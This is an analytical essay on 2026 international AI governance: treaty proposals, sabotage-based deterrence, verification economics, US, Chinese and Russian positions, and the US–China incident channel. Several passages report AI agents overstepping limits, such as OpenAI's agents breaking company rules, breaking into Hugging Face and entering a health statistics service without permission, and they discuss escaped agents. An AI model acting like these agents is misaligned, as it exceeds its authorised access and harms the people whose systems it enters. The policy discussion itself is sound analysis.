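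The ban rests on a judgement that AI developers are not on track to make superintelligent systems pursue human interests. Today's models acquire their behaviour through automated training, and engineers cannot read through the result and correct it line by line, as they can with ordinary software. The draft does not claim to prove that this problem is too hard to solve in time. It notes that a government might want a halt for other reasons, such as fear of a rival's military advantage.

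The treaty's biggest weakness is enforcement. Limiting unmonitored clusters to 16 H100s would require governments to account for smuggled chips, including the many already in China. Its supporters can reply that very few factories make advanced chips, and that the Chinese government would have to help search for hidden chips if it joined. That would be a change for Beijing, which has had no reason to help enforce American export controls, and the argument assumes that it would comply. Better training methods would also let developers do more with the same number of operations. The treaty would therefore restrict research into such methods, which would require monitoring researchers as well as hardware.

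### Threatening to sabotage a rival

In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a form of deterrence that doesn't depend on a treaty. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit; Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google; and Wang founded Scale AI, which supplies training data. They argued that no great power would let a rival build an AI system that could dominate it, and that each could sabotage such a project. They called this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War idea that neither side would launch a nuclear attack if it expected to be destroyed in return.

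A threatened state might first spy on the project. It could then secretly corrupt a training run, launch cyberattacks on the data centre's power supply or cooling, and finally bomb the data centre. If each government expected this, none would try for sudden dominance. Hendrycks and his co-authors wanted governments to agree on the order of escalation in advance and build data centres away from cities. They did not want ordinary AI development to stop, and they urged the United States to stay competitive.

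The theory's main difficulty is that a government has to know when to strike. A nuclear missile launch is visible, but there is no clear moment when an AI model becomes capable of dominating the world. A government may therefore act too late, or start a war over an ordinary model by acting too early. OpenAI took weeks to understand what its own agents were doing, and a foreign spy would usually have known less.

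Defenders of the theory reply that large data centres are hard to hide, that AI companies are fairly easy to spy on, and that nuclear powers also live with vague red lines. This reply is reasonable for a project that needs hundreds of thousands of chips in one place, but weaker if the decisive advance is a better training method, which a few researchers could store on a laptop.

Secret sabotage also makes a weak threat. If a training run fails and the developer blames a software error, the saboteur has gained time but deterred nobody. To change the developer's plans, the saboteur has to let the developer know the run was sabotaged, which invites retaliation. Ukraine's strikes on Yandex's data centres are the closest real example of destroying a rival's AI computing, but they were part of a war, so they are little evidence of whether such a threat would work in peacetime.

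### When does cheating pay?

An agreement to slow down needs a way to detect cheating. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) distinguishes between checks a country can carry out alone and checks that need the other's cooperation. The United States can look for new Chinese data centres in satellite images on its own, but it would need China's permission to send inspectors inside one.

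A toy example shows how good the checks have to be. The numbers are invented. Suppose a government gains 10 by secretly training a banned model, and loses 30 if somebody catches it, in which case it also misses the gain. Obeying the agreement is worth zero. If the chance of detection is *p*, the average result of cheating is:

10 × (1 − *p*) − 30 × *p* = 10 − 40*p*

This is above zero only while *p* is below 10/(10 + 30), or 25%, so the inspectors don't have to catch every cheat. They can also reach 25% gradually, because small chances add up. If they had an independent 5% chance each month of discovering a secret project, they would have a 26% chance of discovering it within six months.

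The example leaves out much of what makes real agreements difficult. It assumes that punishment always follows detection, but Washington's experience with Moscow and Beijing since 2013 gives little reason to expect that. If a government caught cheating had only a one in three chance of losing the 30, its average penalty would be 10, and cheating would be worthwhile until the chance of detection reached 50%.

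The gain from cheating is also a guess. A government that believed the first superintelligence would determine the course of the century might value that gain at 1,000, and cheating would then be worthwhile until the chance of detection passed 97%. People who believe the race is all-or-nothing would therefore be the hardest to hold to an agreement, and they are also the most worried about losing the race.

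Obeying isn't always worth zero, either, because a government that suspects its rival of cheating may expect to lose by obeying. False alarms matter too, since a wrong accusation could end an agreement that both sides were keeping. The example also treats each country as a single decision-maker, but in July OpenAI's agents broke the company's rules without anybody deciding that the benefits outweighed the risks.

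*AI race needs a brake pedal*, a 2026 opinion article in The Korea Times, proposes starting with voluntary promises between labs and moving later to binding rules and an international enforcement body. That order is easier politically, but it puts penalties last, and in the toy example a party always gains by breaking a promise that carries no penalty.

### Washington

Donald Trump rejected a slowdown soon after Amodei's first essay. He stressed the importance of staying ahead of China and said that "whoever wins AI wins", according to a Reuters report cited in *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026).

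He repeated his position to other governments at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen in November. "We oppose any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI," he said, according to ABP Live's *APEC Summit*. He also called AI "almost completely good". He was speaking at a prepared occasion, and his remarks match what American diplomats had told the United Nations a year earlier, so it is fair to treat them as government policy.

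Trump has also said that he does not mind guardrails. The two statements are compatible if he accepts rules that Washington chooses for American companies and objects only to rules that other governments help write. His administration forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June, so it accepts that the state may stop a running system. He did not cite foreign botnets or propaganda as a reason for or against slowing down in either his APEC remarks or his September answer. His stated reason is competition with China.

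Public opinion could make this position harder to hold. An Associated Press-NORC poll from October, cited by josefely, found that 64% of Americans think AI is developing too fast and only 8% too slowly. People can dislike the pace for many reasons, including jobs and electricity use, so the poll doesn't show support for any particular treaty.

### Beijing

The harshest Chinese reply to Amodei came from Global Times, a Communist Party newspaper. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the newspaper's charge that Amodei's plan was meant to hold back China's AI and "uphold Washington's monopolistic hegemony in cutting-edge technology". Global Times often takes a harder line than Chinese diplomats, and an article there isn't a government decision. But the article fits official policy, since the "AI Plus" plan aims to put AI agents and smart devices almost everywhere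 by 2030.

The Chinese government also calls for human control. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 asks developers to ensure that AI always remains under human control, and a year later Xi Jinping agreed with Joe Biden that people should stay in charge of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Beijing sees no conflict between human control and rapid development. Amodei does, and he argues for slowing down because control methods take time to develop and AI is improving faster than they are.

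China also has a practical reason for suspicion. If both countries slowed down equally, China would stay about as far behind as it is now. Amodei wants the United States to keep its lead, maintain the chip controls and stop distillation while it seeks China's cooperation, so he is asking Beijing to accept both a slowdown and the restrictions. Falcucci's letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, argues that it is unrealistic to call China authoritarian and a grave danger and then expect it to negotiate. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) thinks Amodei has mostly asserted, rather than demonstrated, that a Chinese lead would be so dangerous, but agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues.

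Amodei could answer that export controls give the United States time to slow down safely. That may persuade Washington, but it gives China no reason to agree. China would need something in return, such as access to chips or credible limits on American models.

### Moscow

The most quoted Russian response came from Kirill Dmitriev, Putin's special representative for investment and economic cooperation with foreign countries. He said "you can't put the genie back in the bottle" in response to a Financial Times article about Altman, Amodei and Elon Musk wanting to slow AI down, according to the Russian newspaper Argumenty i Fakty. AI policy is not Dmitriev's job, and he was predicting whether a slowdown could work, not announcing what Russia would do.

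Putin's speech in Moscow on 26 November is a better guide to policy. He agreed with Dmitriev that nobody could block the technology, although he wanted limits on AI agents. His remark about a button referred to foreign suppliers cutting Russia off, not to stopping AI. DNA India reported that at APEC he offered to share Russia's AI expertise with other countries in the region.

Russia would lose less from a freeze on frontier models than the United States or China, because it has none. A freeze might even give Russian companies time to catch up. Inspections would be more awkward for the Kremlin, because any treaty that counted chips would require Russia to declare the American ones it imports without their makers' permission, and perhaps to explain who sold them.

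## The 2026 summits and the super intelligence dialogue

None of the three governments wants to halt AI, but the United States and China agreed in 2026 to talk about its dangers. Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. In Washington they announced a regular AI dialogue and the incident channel, neither of which includes Russia. Putin joined them in Shenzhen, but the three presidents' joint declaration doesn't mention AI.

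### From Beijing to Washington

Trump's visit to Beijing from 13 to 15 May was the first by an American president since 2017. He and Xi agreed to launch a dialogue on AI between their governments, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*. Fudan University (2026) thought the visit had helped bring AI into "a more pragmatic framework" for strategic talks. American specialists and others in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* were less sure how much the new channels would achieve.

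The two presidents also agreed to build a relationship of "strategic stability". Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, compared the two governments' accounts and concluded that they meant different things by it, with Washington promoting deals and Beijing promoting a doctrine. In May, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) based the relationship on "fairness and reciprocity". By September, the American text also included the word "respect", which Chinese officials routinely ask for.

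Putin arrived in Beijing days after Trump left. On 20 May he and Xi issued a joint statement on their partnership and a declaration on a multipolar world, parts of which appear in Tracking People's Daily's *Xi & Putin Outline Shared Vision for Multipolarity*. The declaration condemns "certain countries" for restricting the development of others, a complaint that fits American chip controls. It also opposes "hybrid warfare", a term that usually includes hacking and covert propaganda. This was probably a criticism of Western governments and not a promise to stop, since both countries have run such operations themselves. Xi also asked officials to plan cooperation in "frontier fields".

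On 21 July, Reuters reported that Washington and Beijing were planning AI talks. Asia Times (2026) expected the risks of frontier models and the protection of intellectual property to lead the agenda. Chinese state media and commentators claimed that Washington wanted the talks because it feared losing the race, after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries at the Shanghai conference that month. Some Americans did think in July that China had caught up, but Trump said in September that it had not.

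Trump and Xi agreed on a dialogue about two months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which makes it hard to argue that an AI attack pushed the United States and China into negotiating. The break-in could still have influenced the channel they announced later. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent focused on the channel when he met Chinese officials the weekend before the September summit. But neither government mentions Hugging Face in its passage on the channel, so any influence is an inference.

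The first round of the dialogue took place before the summit, as part of the eighth round of trade talks, according to a Chinese Commerce Ministry spokesman in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Both governments describe the November round as the "next exchange", though some reports call it the inaugural one. The Biden administration had held AI talks with Chinese officials in Geneva in May 2024.

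Attaching the AI talks to trade makes them easier to arrange, because the officials already meet. But it also means a dispute unrelated to AI could end them, as happened to the American-Russian working group on cyber incidents after Russia annexed Crimea. The current trade truce with China lasts only until January 2027, and a quarrel over tariffs or rare earths could interrupt the AI talks.

### Two texts, almost word for word

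The White House published its account of the summit, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), late on 25 September. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published its list, *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), the next day. The American wording below comes from The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026).

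| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | Exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | Exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The passages are so similar that the two sides probably negotiated them together. They commit each government only to attending the talks and helping to set up a channel. Neither government has to slow development, admit inspectors or share a model. Once the channel exists, neither has to send a warning, even about an escaped agent, although staying silent would go against the spirit of the agreement.

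Trump made clear that he wanted nothing stronger. In CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". He also said he didn't want to open American AI up to China, because the United States was at least a year ahead and perhaps two. Most estimates of the gap, including his own government's, are smaller.

Beijing wants the talks to lead to global AI governance. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, called the dialogue an "important pathway" to that goal and repeated that the United Nations should have a central role, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. The Trump administration rejects such a role for the UN, so the two governments have agreed to talk but disagree about what the talks should lead to.

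Their armed forces also plan to sign a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". The memorandum could create a second channel for some of the same emergencies. If an AI agent got into a military network, officials would have to decide quickly whether to use the AI channel, the military one or both.

### "Super intelligence"

Trump announced the new name on 22 September, before the UN General Assembly, and argued that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. The White House said that Xi had agreed to the term, but Trump wrote only that Xi "seemed to like" it, according to Mint, an Indian business newspaper. China's foreign ministry said that it "respects the US side's wording", but continued to write "AI".

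In September, the White House website listed "Lead the World in AI" among the president's priorities. By November, when the White House published the *U.S.-Russia-China Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), the item read "Lead the World in SI".

The change is mostly harmless, but people can confuse the new term with what researchers mean by "superintelligence". VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that in November Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, called for a ban on "artificial superintelligence". She meant systems that don't exist yet, but someone using the White House's definition could think she wanted to ban chatbots. The same confusion could affect the channel if an official decided that an accident with an ordinary model was too minor to be an "SI incident", though the parallel Chinese text makes that less likely.

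Moscow objected more strongly than Beijing. In Sputnik's *Russia Concerned About US Renaming AI to 'Super Intelligence'* (2026), Deputy Foreign Minister Alexander Alimov called the new name a departure from the principle that people should keep control over important decisions, and tied it to an American strategy of technological dominance. Trump openly wants the United States to dominate AI. But renaming AI doesn't take decisions away from people, and Russia itself has opposed both a treaty on autonomous weapons and a UN resolution on human control of nuclear command.

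### What would count as an incident?

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent gave the fullest American description of the talks. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he wanted to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping people in charge of them. Each government would also be able to alert the other directly to serious incidents.

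EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that China's public summary didn't list those subjects. Neither government had said who would staff the channel, what would trigger a warning or what should happen after one.

Three specialists suggested to VOA where the threshold might lie. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge thought one likely trigger was an autonomous AI agent accessing websites or other internet resources in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI attack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson said that if an incident affected nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure, word should quickly reach both leaders.

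OpenAI says that in June 2026 one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service, but that it found no evidence of access to individual patients' records. If a model did the same in China, Triolo's threshold would require a warning, but Chan's probably wouldn't. A low threshold could produce so many warnings that officials stop taking them seriously, while a high one could delay the first warning until after a hospital had closed.

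The channel is poorly suited to deliberate attacks. A government that had ordered a break-in would have no reason to report it, although the victim could use the channel to ask about it, as Washington did with Moscow in 2016. The channel would therefore have done little about Volt Typhoon or GTG-1002. It could even give an attacker a new excuse, by letting it describe a deliberate break-in as an accident involving an AI agent. The other side would need technical records to judge whether that was true.

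Warnings of real accidents depend on companies noticing them and telling their governments. Triolo said both countries would first need rules that make major AI companies report serious incidents. California already has such a law, which generally gives developers 15 days to tell state officials about a critical safety incident. That is a long time for a foreign ministry trying to work out who has attacked its country's hospitals. OpenAI took more than a week to connect its agents with the attack on Hugging Face.

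The staff who run the channel would need enough technical knowledge to understand a report and enough authority to contact a minister at any hour. Triolo suggested placing them in existing AI safety institutes or new regulators. In the United States that could mean CAISI, although the Treasury has led the talks. Neither government has named an office.

Deciding what to share is even harder. To explain how an agent escaped, an official might have to disclose which model it used, which security flaw it found and what the developer failed to notice, all of which would help a rival. Chan proposed starting with non-sensitive technical information, and Triolo thought the channel's survival in tense periods would depend on how well each side protected what it received. In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article summarised by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argued that the countries also need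 a common understanding of how to respond. Otherwise, one side could still mistake a technical failure for an attack.

The modest results may be close to the limit of what relations between the United States and China allow. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, said cooperation was difficult because China was close enough behind the United States to believe it could catch up. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University thought the realistic aim was to discuss how each country sees the risks and what it can do at home to reduce them.

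Bessent has suggested that later rounds also cover autonomous agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups. These subjects would bring the talks closer to the attacks that AI makes possible. But they concern accidents and third parties, so Washington and Beijing can cooperate on them without admitting anything about their own intelligence services.

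### Shenzhen

Xi broke nearly five decades of precedent by welcoming Trump at Shenzhen's airport on 18 November, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Two days earlier, Washington had restricted Chinese companies' access to rented chips. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, thought Beijing saw Trump as its best hope of preventing further controls, because officials below him were driving the latest ones.

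When the two presidents met on 19 November, Xi called for more coordination on AI's safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Chinese account also included a promise of greater cooperation on AI, but neither side announced a major breakthrough.

The most specific result came from Bessent the next day. In a television interview reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he said that the presidents had agreed to keep people involved in "any military decisions that SI makes". He also described the agreement more narrowly, saying that no "major military operation" should start without a human being involved. The first version would cover a drone choosing a single target, but the second might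 not.

Either version would go beyond the 2024 statement by Biden and Xi, which dealt only with the use of nuclear weapons. But VOA points out that no written statement from the meeting contains the agreement. Xi's remark about human control is consistent with the agreement but much more general. Without a text, the two militaries have no shared definition of "major" or "involved".

A loose rule might fail when it was needed. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's army wanted to use AI to make decisions faster than its enemies. Unless governments define which decisions people must make, he said, commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendation and do little more than press the button.

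Bessent also linked foreign hacking directly to American AI policy, which officials rarely do. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi did not discuss Nvidia's Huang* (2026) quotes him as saying that American labs, if they keep their lead, are "our shield" against foreign AI and "exploits by foreign actors". According to the Straits Times, he meant dangerous Chinese models used in cyberattacks. He thus cited AI-enabled attacks as a reason for the United States to stay ahead, but he named no particular operation, and the argument also suits the companies that his government wants to promote.

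Trump and Bessent both said that the alleged spying case most in the news that week, the scandal around Nvidia's Jensen Huang, did not come up in the talks with Xi. The presidents may have avoided the subject because it could have spoiled the meeting. Its absence is evidence that they can discuss AI without discussing each other's spies.

On the flight home, Trump told NBC News that he and Xi had talked about some limits on super intelligence, according to Mynet, a Turkish news site, but he didn't say which. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* cites a Fox News report in which Trump said both leaders wanted regulations. But at the APEC summit, he had just spoken against controlling the technology. He may have meant the rule on military decisions, which would put little burden on American AI companies.

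### After Shenzhen

Bessent and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice premier, lead the dialogue. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that the two sides had scheduled the next round for 27 November and were preparing for it through the trade talks, online and in person. It is unclear whether the round took place that day or what it produced. The presidents' conversation in Shenzhen doesn't answer either question, because leaders can endorse a dialogue at a summit without doing its technical work.

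Trump and Xi could next make an announcement at the G20 summit in December, at Trump's golf club in Doral, near Miami, where they expect to hold their fourth meeting of the year. Chips and minerals may take up most of their attention. Beijing's suspension of its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the United States was due to expire in late November. The two governments have promised an action plan for their relationship of strategic stability, which would be an obvious place to specify who responds to messages on the AI channel.

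### The three-power declaration

Putin waited while Trump and Xi's meeting on 19 November extended into an unplanned lunch. The three then held what their declaration calls a "historic trilateral Summit". Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) gives the Chinese text, which has four points. The American version's title lists the United States first and China last.

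The first point commits the three countries to reforming the United Nations so that it responds better to global challenges, but it proposes no specific reform. All three have a veto in the Security Council, but they can't amend the UN Charter alone, because that takes two-thirds of the members, including Britain and France. China and the United States also disagree about the UN's role in AI, so even this shared commitment wouldn't settle what the UN should do about AI.

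Under the second point, the three countries "plan to increase" their production and supply of refined fuels, but they set no quantities or dates. Trump had asked Xi for this in September, when fuel prices were high and Iran was asserting control over the Strait of Hormuz. This point is the most practical of the four, and anyone with trade figures could check whether supplies had risen.

The third concerns the International Criminal Court. The declaration stresses the consent of states and the immunity of their officials, and says that the court "must not abuse" its jurisdiction. None of the three countries has joined the court. Putin gains the most, because the court has sought his arrest since 2023 over the deportation of Ukrainian children. Trump is also in dispute with the court and has imposed sanctions on its judges.

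The last point repeats that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev agreed on this statement in 1985, and the five established nuclear powers repeated it in January 2022, the month before Russia invaded Ukraine. The promise of a three-way dialogue on nuclear risks and the spread of nuclear weapons is more useful because the countries could carry it out.

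This was the natural place for a promise to keep people in control of nuclear weapons. China and the United States had already made that promise and Russia hadn't, so its reluctance may explain the omission. But Washington and Beijing may not have tried to include it. Trump told NBC that his talks with the other leaders had been largely about Ukraine. A passage on AI would also have required agreement on a name for the technology, and Moscow objected to "super intelligence", the term Washington insisted on.

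At the three-way meeting, Xi said that China, the United States and Russia should be friends and partners, avoid confrontation and hold to peaceful coexistence. He warned against the "Thucydides trap", the political scientist Graham Allison's name for the danger of war between a rising power and an established one. Xi was talking about states, and Mynet's account of his remarks does not connect coexistence with AI systems. In September, China's Commerce Ministry listed peaceful coexistence among the principles behind the trade talks that included the first AI round. But Chinese diplomats use the phrase in so many settings that its use there is little evidence of AI policy.

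### Russia outside the dialogue

Putin called the three-way talks extremely useful and said he would very much like them to continue, in the same format or another. His officials are less consistent about AI. Alimov says Russia favours cooperation based on the UN Charter, equality between states, and developers' compliance with national law. Defence24 reports that a UN committee has approved a Russian resolution on AI, which fits this approach.

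Kirill Dmitriev, the envoy who had dismissed a slowdown, is seeking business instead. At the AI Journey conference in Moscow, he said that Chinese "and even American colleagues" were interested in joint projects, including data centres. He named no company, and American export controls would hinder any project that needed advanced chips.

Two days before Putin's speech at the conference, Dmitriev wrote online that Russia had the cheapest and most abundant energy in the world "for SI", and added, "Bottleneck solved." Alimov had criticised that term six weeks earlier, but Dmitriev presumably used it because his job is to interest Americans. Putin's complaint about electricity shortages at the conference doesn't necessarily contradict Dmitriev, because a country can have plenty of gas and still lack the power stations and cables that a data centre needs.

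There is a good case for limiting the AI dialogue to the United States and China. Their companies make the models most likely to cause a serious accident, and Russia has little experience testing frontier models that it could share. Two governments can also agree more easily than three, and Russia's conduct at the Geneva weapons conference suggests that it might use a seat in the dialogue to bargain over Ukraine. American officials would struggle to justify explaining an American model's weaknesses to a government whose hackers had used Claude against Ukraine.

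The case for including Russia rests on the damage an accident could do there. An agent that escapes from a laboratory in California could break into a Russian network as easily as a Chinese one. If it reached a system connected with nuclear forces, officers in Moscow might have little time to decide whether the United States had attacked. Russian intelligence services also run operations with American and Chinese models, so an agreement between the United States and China leaves out one of the most active users.

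These arguments apply to different parts of the arrangement. Including Russia in the exchange of testing methods would add little and could help its hackers. A warning line would not require Washington to share those methods. The United States and Russia could add accidents with AI agents to the subjects that the link between their nuclear risk centres already covers. They could also raise such accidents in the nuclear talks promised in Shenzhen. Warning Moscow would still reveal something about an American failure, but much less than letting it guess would.
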